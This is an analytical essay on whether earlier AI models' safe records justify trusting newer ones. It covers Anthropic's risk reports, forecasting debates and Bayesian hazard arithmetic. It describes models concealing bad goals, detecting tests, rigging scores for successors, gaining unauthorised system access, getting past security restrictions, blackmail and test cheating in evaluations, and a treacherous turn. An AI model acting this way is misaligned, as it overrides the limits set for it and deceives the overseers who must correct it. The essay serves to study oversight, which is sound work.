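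Nothing special happens at a factor of five, and a model just below the limit could still be dangerous. But because Anthropic chose the numbers before it knew which later models would exceed them, it has less room to decide afterwards that an awkward new model is similar enough. Such conditions can exclude real models. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which used earlier conditions, covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

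### A chain of small steps

A series of models can change a great deal without any single step being large. If each new model goes through four times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the last, none reaches the fivefold limit, but the third successor goes through 64 times as many as Opus 4.6. The limit on reasoning doesn't have this weakness, because Anthropic always measures the gain from Opus 4.6. A long enough series of improving models should therefore exceed one of the limits tied to Opus 4.6, and the company would have to make its case again.

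When Anthropic does so, it will probably compare the new model with a more recent predecessor, so the reference point will move. This is legitimate if people have thoroughly tested and used each model in the chain before Anthropic relies on it. An engineer with good evidence that the current bridge is sound doesn't need to worry that it barely resembles a bridge from ten designs ago.

The chain becomes unreliable if each period of use reveals less than the one before. Suppose a model with bad goals has a 90% chance of giving itself away, and each new generation is slightly better at concealment, so that the chance drops by ten percentage points each time. After seven generations it is 20%. An incident-free record that once cut the odds of bad goals by nine tenths now cuts them by only a fifth, although no two neighbouring models differed much. Comparing each model only with the last would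 miss the cumulative change. A developer would need to directly measure models' ability to conceal their goals and set a fixed limit on it, which is the purpose of Anthropic's condition about SHADE-Arena.

A fault missed in one model can also distort the assessment of the next. Opus 4.5 and earlier models helped to run and score the tests of Opus 4.6. If one of them had secretly had bad goals, it could have given Opus 4.6 misleadingly good marks. Anthropic relies mostly on dozens of hours of human checks on the scoring models' output, but it also cites the good behaviour of Opus 4.5 in use. A missed fault could therefore weaken both that record and the test results.

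Developers may also release a new model before they have learned about problems with earlier ones. Opus 4.6 had been on sale for about two months when Anthropic cited its record in assessing Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company discovered only in August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January.

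The argument is more convincing when the newer model is the weaker one, because experience with the stronger model can help developers predict the newer one's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, is an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model concludes that it did not extend the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Opus 4.8 still needed its own assessment, since a weaker model can have worse goals.

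### Less weight for Mythos Preview

The first large test of the argument came in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives "less overall weight" to continuity than before, because the gap in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. Anthropic still treated the record of earlier models as some evidence about the new one, because it judged that the models were alike in the aspects of development most relevant to alignment. It redacted some of the supporting detail to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders cannot fully judge how alike the models were.

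Anthropic also changed its reason for thinking it would have seen warning signs. In February it stressed how widely people used the earlier models. In April it added that those models could not reliably hide bad goals over a large volume of use. This strengthens the evidence that the earlier models were safe, but it makes the argument harder to extend to stronger models, because the ability to hide things tends to grow with other abilities. Mythos Preview already seemed more reliable than its predecessors at keeping its written reasoning from revealing what it was doing. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models had also become less useful, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than the Claude Sonnet 4 models used in them.

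These doubts left Anthropic with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the forms of sabotage the company had studied, which was less confidence than it had in earlier models. Its confidence was lower because Mythos Preview was more capable, including at some kinds of concealment, and because the model was sometimes willing to take improper actions to get around an obstacle in its work. In an extreme case, it might, for example, get past a security restriction and leave a permanent weakness behind.

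Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but also posed a higher risk than any earlier one. Both can be true because the company treats the risk as having two parts, the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a new model is half as likely as the old one to make an attempt but four times as likely to succeed, the risk doubles.

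Even if the continuity argument works perfectly, it shows only that the new model's goals are probably no worse than the old one's. It cannot show that the old safeguards are still sufficient, because a more capable model may do more damage with the same tendencies. Anthropic drew the same conclusion, writing that "it is not enough to maintain risk mitigations as capabilities increase". It said it would have to improve its safeguards faster than before to keep the risk low.

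The first version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* said the company had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, Anthropic narrowed this to claim only an achievable path to significant improvement on at least the kinds of failure it had found in Mythos Preview. Experience with a model helps a developer fix the faults that model displayed, but it helps much less with kinds of fault that no model has displayed yet.

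### The change of rating in August 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which was broader than the report on Opus 4.6, also rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April the rating for Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. If anything, the assessed risk rose more than the labels show, because the February definition of sabotage included innocent mistakes in important work and the later definitions did not.

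The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, gives the continuity argument a limited role. One of its main claims is that these models are "very unlikely" to have an unknown kind of misalignment that is both severe and pervasive, meaning present across a wide range of situations. Anthropic claims only that experience with earlier models makes this "unlikely". It adds evidence from deliberately misaligned models, the training process and its alignment assessment to reach "very unlikely". The report's listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make the record of earlier models a poor guide.

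A clean record and a clean assessment would be stronger evidence together if they could fail only for unrelated reasons. If each cut the odds of danger to a fifth of their previous value and the two were independent, together they would cut the odds to one twenty-fifth. But a model good enough at concealment could produce both, and for such a model neither result is evidence of safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. He thinks the models probably don't have these abilities yet, but expects this to become less true over time. He also points out that the evidence comes from tests, and that a model with strong covert abilities might detect when it was being tested.

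Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light by now, though he suspects that Anthropic makes too much of part of its argument from earlier models. He is more sceptical that problems limited to special circumstances would have been noticed. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has an unusually good opportunity to gain something. Years of ordinary use might include few such moments. A more capable and independent model would meet more of them, so its predecessors' good behaviour would be an incomplete guide. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice the signs, since it overlooked its models' unauthorised access to real websites until events at OpenAI prompted a review.

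By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's individual claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it raised its rating to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain of those claims. It had not found a model with hidden goals. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and observes that Anthropic had rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total could hardly be "very low".

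The incidents also show that similar models can share faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to poor operational security and partly to two flaws in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in documents about earlier models. If a new model probably lacks hidden goals because its predecessors lacked them, then it probably also has its predecessors' known flaws, unless training has removed them. A more capable model can do more harm with those flaws.

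Outside reviewers could check only some of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. From the report, the reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not search the company's logs for warning signs it had missed. Such a search would be most useful for checking the premise that nobody has seen anything worrying.

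METR had much more access when it examined a different section of the report, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI does speed up research substantially, the continuity argument will become weaker, because successive models may differ more in ability and people will have less time to use each one before the next arrives.

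Model 2 shows how hard it can be to decide whether two models are similar. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz points out that Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead on a general index of capability. But it scored 62.8% on a measure of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects that the general index understates the difference, perhaps because Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. The research measure, on which the difference was not small, is probably more relevant to the risk that a model might sabotage research.

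Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, so only people inside the company will gain much experience with it. If a later model closely resembles Model 2, the case for trusting it will rest on use by far fewer people, on a narrower range of tasks, than the case for trusting Opus 4.6 did. Keeping a powerful model in-house may well be the right precaution, but it leaves the company with less evidence about the next model.

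## The argument that safe steps do not refute a warning

Anthropic gave the record of its earlier models less weight once a new model was much stronger than the last. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a more general case for doing so. He argues that if a danger begins at some unknown point, people can take many safe steps towards it without learning much about how near it is.

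### The rising dose

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes a patient who wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether the drug is safe. The patient takes it anyway and is fine. The doctor accepts that 100 mg was safe and warns against going higher, but the patient is fine after 250 mg, and again after 500 mg. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

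In Alexander's view, the doctor was not wrong. The doctor said that some dose would kill, that nobody knew which, and that it might be the next one, but never predicted that 250 mg would kill. "Maybe now" expresses a modest probability, and one safe dose doesn't contradict it. Anyone who wants to warn people in time about a danger at an unknown point has to start early, so the first few warnings will probably not be followed by harm.

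Alexander makes the same point about Fidel Castro's death. If a pundit predicted that Castro would die in a given year and he didn't, the sensible estimate of his chance of dying the next year still came from the actuarial table, and it was slightly higher because he was a year older.

Alexander then applies the argument to laws that use compute thresholds. These laws estimate a model's likely power from the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which is easier to establish than what the model can do. SB 1047, the California bill, set such a threshold. In Alexander's paraphrase, the bill's critics argued that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10^23 operations and then 10^24, that both turned out to be safe, and that there was therefore no reason to listen when they worried about 10^25. He replies that it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important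 systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. Since the open question is when AI will be able to do these things, he thinks it is worth checking each time whether it already can.

A duty to test implies only that the chance of finding a problem is worth the expense of looking, not that harm is expected. A legislator could vote for tests at 10^23 operations while expecting every model of that size to pass.

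Alexander's Ukraine example starts with even odds between the theory that each step carries a 2% risk of harm and the theory that it carries none. Three safe steps lower the probability of the risky theory only from 50% to 48.5%, and it would take 109 to push it below 10%. Waiting is a poor way to find out, because if the risky theory were true, there would be an 89% chance of the harm occurring by the 109th step.

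A release counts as a step only if it takes a new risk. Taking another 100 mg next week doesn't show whether 250 mg is safe, just as releasing a cheaper version of an existing model may not show whether a stronger one is. So 109 steps may be more than it sounds, even though developers release many models a year.

The drug story leaves out milder symptoms, which a real doctor would check for. A patient who would die at 1,000 mg might well feel ill at 500 mg. If milder symptoms usually come first, three doses without any symptoms are much better evidence of safety than three doses without a death. Safe steps are therefore better evidence when near misses tend to come before the harm and somebody is looking for them.

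### Harms that weak models could not have caused

A related objection is that nobody expected the weaker models to cause the feared harms. GPT-2 could not have taken over a computer network, so its failure to do so was equally probable whether or not the fear about later systems was sound, which makes the likelihood ratio one. Even if a pessimist had given each of twenty early models a 0.1% chance of causing the harm, twenty releases without incident would lower an observer's confidence that the fear was sound only from 50% to 49.5%.

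This argument has to be made separately for each harm. For example, some people expected earlier models to swing elections, and the fact that none did counts against their warning. They cannot say afterwards that they meant only stronger models.

A long safety record could also mislead people about the safety of later systems. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI runs trains, cars and military robots. A driverless truck crashes and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer. By then the critics have a long history of failed predictions, and large industries depend on the technology. A research group tests a much more general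 AI in a closed environment and finds that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. The researchers then let it out, with fatal results.

Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. An AI might deliberately behave well while it is weak. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure trust the next system more. But the turn can also happen without pretence. In another of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the only way it can do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Once it is clever enough, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was genuine but didn't predict what it would do later.

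Bostrom's story shows that a good record is compatible with disaster, but not that disaster is likely. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack similar reasoning in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its real goals, because its developer trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI start-up Mechanize, answer that one could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take this possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

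They are right that evidence which fits both hypotheses equally well gives no reason to become more suspicious. It leaves the starting probability unchanged. In the cookie case that probability is tiny, because poisonings are rare and people know their colleagues well. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the starting probability, and counting safe releases cannot settle that disagreement.

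### Worries one can foresee

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried about an AI catastrophe after each impressive release, such as GPT-4. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he argues that a release should make people more worried only if it surprises them. If they already expected a model that good, they should have been worried in advance.

He gives the example of someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person would put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. The probability today should then be

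0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

It is inconsistent to put the risk of catastrophe from a stronger model at 10% today, because current models seem harmless, while expecting to say 50% on meeting such a model. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He once estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together, the figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems were built, but he realised that he would be much more frightened than that if they arrived.

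A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, and this rule also limits how much more worried they can expect to become. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Thorstad should have been at least 99.99% sure that he would never see evidence that raised his estimate above 0.2%. The rule applies equally to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% certain of doom should think there is less than a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

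Suppose a developer's current models seem safe, but its staff expect to be alarmed by the models it will have in two years. If a safeguard takes two years to build, they should start on it today. The current models' good record is no reason to delay, because the staff already expect that record to stop being relevant.

It can also be reasonable to grow more worried while nothing goes wrong. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that, if it exists, it is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile down the river. When the boat passes that point and there is no sign, the risk rises to 10%, although the journey has been calm. Somebody who thinks that very powerful AI will probably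 arrive, and that it carries a small risk of catastrophe, is in a similar position. Each year of progress makes its arrival more certain without showing how dangerous it will be.

This argument works only if the passenger can't hear from upstream how big the waterfall is. Carlsmith thinks some AI dangers may be just as hard to detect in advance, but that people should expect clues about many of them and look hard for those clues. If they find none, they should worry less.

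### How risky the next step is

"AI is probably safe" does not imply "the next model is probably safer than the last", though people often treat them as the same conclusion. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows why. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a lost letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and that each drawer is equally likely to hold it. After seven empty drawers, the probability that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, but the probability that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

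The arithmetic is the same when the hidden object is dangerous. Falk and her colleagues discuss a party in a Graham Greene novel at which six guests take turns pulling a Christmas cracker. Five crackers contain large cheques. The host says the sixth contains a bomb, but he may be bluffing. If the chance of a bluff is 1/2, the first guest's risk is 1/12. If five guests survive, the probability that there was ever a bomb falls from 1/2 to 1/7. The last guest's risk is also 1/7, because any bomb must be in the one remaining cracker.

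Suppose an AI developer plans to climb 20 levels of capability. There is a 1/2 probability that the climb has no dangerous threshold. Otherwise the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the 20 steps, and the first model to reach it causes the harm. The hazard, which is the probability of harm at the next step given none so far, starts at 1/2 × 1/20 = 1/40.

Now suppose that ten steps pass safely. The probability of getting this far was

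1/2 + (1/2 × 10/20) = 3/4,

where the first term covers the case of no threshold and the second covers a threshold in the upper half of the climb. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is no threshold is now (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. The remaining 1/3 is spread over ten steps instead of twenty, so the hazard at the eleventh step is 1/30. The observer is right to feel better about the climb as a whole, yet the next step is a third more dangerous than the first one was.

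The answer is very different if every step carries the same unknown risk. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied this case, treating every possible value of the risk, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely before any trials. His rule of succession, as given in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials. If all k steps so far have been safe, the hazard of the next step is 1/(k + 2), which falls with every safe step.

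Laplace's assumptions rule out a risk of exactly zero. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane instead gave zero risk a starting probability of one half. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that the estimated risk then falls much faster, to 1/(k + 2)² after k safe trials.

| Safe steps so far | Hazard with a threshold at one of 20 steps, or none | Hazard with an unknown constant risk | Hazard with an unknown constant risk that may be zero |
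|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/40 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/30 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 19 | 1/21 | 1/21 | 1/441 |

Laplace's rule starts from a high risk estimate of 1/2, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the direction of change doesn't depend on that starting point. An observer who had already seen 38 safe steps would estimate the constant risk at 1/40, the same as the initial risk in the threshold model. Ten more safe steps would lower that estimate to 1/50, whereas in the threshold model they would raise it to 1/30.

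Part of the dispute over AI is therefore about whether the risk is better described as a threshold or as constant. A threshold fits harms that require a particular ability, such as designing a working pathogen, while a constant risk fits harms that depend mostly on luck, such as whether a criminal happens to try something that models of every strength could already help with. How abruptly new abilities appear is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between abilities.

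For a single climb, however, Laplace's rule gives exactly the same forecasts as a model in which the threshold lies at the first step with probability 1/2, at the second with probability 1/6, at the third with probability 1/12, and so on. So it matters less whether there is a threshold than where people expect it to be. Someone who thought trouble was most likely in the early steps should be relieved to have passed them, while someone who thought it equally likely at any step up to some limit should be more nervous about each new step. Since Alexander considers it almost certain that AI becomes dangerous eventually, he should be more nervous still. If a threshold is certain to lie on the 20-step climb and is equally likely to be at any step, the chance of hitting it on the next step rises from 1/20 to 1/10 after ten safe steps.

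Laplace himself warned against applying his rule where people know how something works. He believed that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, which by his rule gives a chance of about one in 1.8 million that it will not rise tomorrow. But he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will. Knowing the mechanism can also justify less confidence than the rule gives. Developers are deliberately making each model more capable than the last, so it would be odd to treat their releases as repetitions of one trial.

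The threshold model is also unrealistic, because it assumes that harm follows as soon as an AI model crosses the threshold. In practice, a model might be able to help someone start an epidemic for years before anyone used it that way. Suppose instead that each step at or beyond the threshold has only a 20% chance of leading to the harm. After ten steps without harm, the probability that there is no threshold has risen to about 60%, rather than 67%, and there is an 11% chance that the developer has already crossed it without knowing. The chance of harm at the next step is about 2.7%, up from 0.5% at the first step.

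### When a warner should lose credit

These arguments do not excuse people who keep making confident predictions that fail. Alexander invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators if they win. They win several times and do neither. He thinks people should stop listening to her, because there is no reason for the chance of a dictatorship to rise with each election until it reaches certainty.

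His arithmetic shows how quickly Penny should lose credibility. Suppose you put the chance of a dictatorship at 0.00001% per term and she puts it at 90%. If you think each of you is equally likely to be right, your estimate should move to 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, those three terms would barely have reduced her credibility.

The example should separate whether the risk grows over time, which determines what to expect next, from how much trust a forecaster loses, which depends on the probability she gave. A doctor who said that each dose had a 90% chance of killing the patient would deserve little trust after three safe doses, even though drugs do become more toxic at higher doses.

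Several warnings from September 2026 can be judged this way. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

Hubinger's estimate has a date and a number, but waiting can do almost nothing to discredit it, and no one would survive to see extinction confirm it. Suppose an observer thinks Hubinger and a rival who sees no risk are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes without extinction, the observer should still give Hubinger's estimate a 47% chance of being correct if his figure was 10%.

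Sceptics' predictions have the same problem. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, predicts in the full headline that this will not happen by 2030. He will probably be right, but someone who put the risk at 10% for the whole decade would also expect that. More usefully, Marcus says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how a superintelligent machine with a motive to destroy humanity would kill everyone. If he is right, people should have started with a lower estimate, whatever the record of releases.

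Amodei's warning has a short deadline, which makes it easier to check, but "could" does not specify a probability. If he meant 50%, an observer should trust him considerably less after a quiet year. If he meant 5% and a rival said 1%, an observer who had trusted them equally should lower their trust in him only from 50% to 49%. Amodei has also written that biological risks "may soon follow" those from hacking. That claim gives no probability or date, so no quiet year could refute it.

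A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people heeded the warning. Amodei made his warning while calling on companies and governments to pace the development of frontier models. If they do, and the harm does not occur, that will not show that he was wrong. The widespread computer failures that people feared on 1 January 2000 did not happen, but programmers had spent years repairing the date fault that was expected to cause them. To judge such a warning fairly, an observer needs to know what the forecaster expected to happen if nobody acted.

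Some sceptics cite the long history of failed prophecies. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. He also quotes the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. These claims by eminent people are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but a weaker reason to dismiss someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%. The prime minister was also partly right, since the next war was worse than the last, even though the armies hardly used the chemical weapons he and others feared.

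If a company would warn about its products whether or not they were dangerous, perhaps to make them sound powerful, its warnings are poor evidence of danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that this motive cannot explain the warnings about AI, because many of the company leaders who give them said the same things before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. That answers the charge of salesmanship, though sincere researchers can still be mistaken.

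### Predictions that could count against the warning

The most serious objection to the argument is that nothing could refute it. Barnett and colleagues accept that Yudkowsky and Soares need not produce a hostile superintelligence to prove their case. But they write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easy it would be to make today's language models friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along.

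The same criticism applies to Alexander's reasoning when people use it carelessly. They can still say "it might be the next one" after 10, 100 or 1,000 safe models. In principle, they should become more doubtful that a threshold exists with each safe step. In the threshold model, ten safe steps raised the probability of no threshold to 2/3. Someone whose estimate that a threshold exists never falls is assuming that it certainly exists, and needs a reason for that assumption other than the possibility that the threshold is close.

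Another fault is to accept evidence in only one direction. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks as signs that AI models have alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that these are recognisably human kinds of misbehaviour. Whoever is right, the absence of such cases would have had to count against the theory. Carlsmith complains that some people who worry about AI apply a double standard, and recalls one who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort.

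People who worry about AI can name evidence that would reassure them when asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent track records. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would worry less if it was no, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing.

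That counters the claim that no evidence could reassure worried people, but the effect was small. The institute expected the answer to the question to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. By the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. In terms of the threshold model, many of the sceptics agreed that there might well be a threshold but placed it at a much higher level of capability.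 Both groups would expect to see a few safe releases.

A prediction that could change an observer's mind would name an event observable before any catastrophe, set a deadline, and give a probability clearly different from the sceptics'. Suppose a worried researcher says there is a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, independent testers will catch a frontier model trying to disable its monitoring during ordinary work, and a sceptic says 10%. An observer who started out giving each of them a 50% chance of being right should lower the researcher's chance to 31% if the event doesn't happen and raise it to 86% if it does. The researcher would also have to explain in advance why the event bears on catastrophe. The institute's participants found that some common subjects of argument, including near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI ability, did little to divide the two groups.

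Some forecasters who warn about AI publish testable predictions and later grade them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*, and acknowledges that progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was surprisingly slow. By its main measure, progress ran at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, it estimates, an AI takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of during 2027. This grading makes the forecasters easier to trust about the speed of progress, but it doesn't test their view of what a superintelligent AI would do.

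Short-term forecasting accuracy has so far been little help in deciding whom to believe about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The participants underestimated AI progress. The best general forecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. But across the tournament, the people with the most accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

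## What a clean record can show about rare catastrophes

A clean record is fair evidence against a likely event, but whether it is evidence against an unlikely one depends on how many chances the event has had to happen. Many people feel that a real danger would have become apparent by now. A 2015 column in the magazine of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, imagines how the public might answer experts who keep predicting a "Digital Pearl Harbor": "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now". There is a simple way to work out how many chances are enough for that answer to hold for an unlikely event.

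### The rule of three

Let p be the probability of harm in one trial, and assume that the trials are independent and equally risky. The probability of n harmless trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the risk were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" By this rule, a surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 3%.

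That figure is an upper bound, and the surgeon's true rate may be far lower. Anyone with other evidence about the rate should use it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that bounds meant to be conservative can backfire when people use them to make decisions. Suppose a doctor must choose between an old drug that kills 5% of patients and a new one that has killed none of the 30 people who have taken it. The upper bound on the new drug's death rate is about 10%. If the doctor treats this as the actual rate, they will choose the old drug, which may well be more dangerous.

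### What counts as a trial

A billion harmless conversations with AI models put an upper bound of about 3 per billion on the rate of harm per conversation. That bound still allows up to 3,000 harmful events in the next trillion conversations, which might be tolerable if each were a botched recipe, but not if each were an epidemic. Lowering the bound to one event per trillion conversations would require three trillion conversations without harm.

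If we count releases instead, twenty harmless ones show only that the risk per release is below about 14%. At that upper limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten releases would be 78%. (The Space Shuttle completed 24 missions before the loss of Challenger.) To show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 per release, developers would need about 3,000 clean releases, which would take more than 57 years at one a week.

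The arithmetic is right in both cases, so how reassuring the record looks depends on the choice of unit. *The Denominator Problem in Statistical Evidence* describes the same problem in lawsuits, where the two sides may disagree about what to divide the number of violations by. It notes that a broad denominator "can make a localized violation look small", while a narrow one can make a limited practice look pervasive.

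Most conversations with an AI model could not lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that only one in ten million is with a person who wants to make a biological weapon and has the skill to use good advice. A clean record of a billion conversations then includes only 100 relevant ones, so the upper bound on the risk in each of those is about 3%, not 3 per billion.

The unit used to count incident-free trials should match the way the harm would arise. For fraud, it might be one attempt by a criminal to get help. For a harmful goal that a model picked up in training, it is closer to one training run, because every conversation with that model involves the same goal.

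### One flaw, a billion conversations

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a flaw in a model is present in all of its conversations, so they are not independent evidence about that flaw. If a model would do serious harm only when it had a chance to copy itself unobserved, and no such chance has arisen, a billion conversations without incident were equally likely with or without this flaw, so they are no evidence that the model lacks it.

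Heavy use without incident is much better evidence about flaws that everyday events trigger at random. If a trigger turned up in one conversation in 100 million, a billion conversations would include it about ten times on average, and the chance that it never occurred would be less than 1 in 20,000. This is a good reason to think that a widely used model has no common and obvious fault. But it doesn't cover triggers that have yet to occur anywhere, such as a jailbreak that nobody has invented or a degree of autonomy that nobody has allowed. When one of these does occur, it may cause harm through every copy of the model at once.

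The conversations also provide little evidence about a different model. If a developer wants to know how often its training produces a dangerous model, a billion conversations with one model give it a sample of one. Another billion would test that model more thoroughly but would not enlarge the sample.

A system's record also depends on who uses it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to the next. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes the same point about AI. A model's record with office workers is therefore weak evidence about what skilled attackers could do with it.

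### Proving that software almost never fails

Engineers ran into these limits in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers began to fly passenger aircraft. The usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

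Littlewood and Strigini asked what a period of perfect operation shows about the future. They assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no other knowledge of it. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

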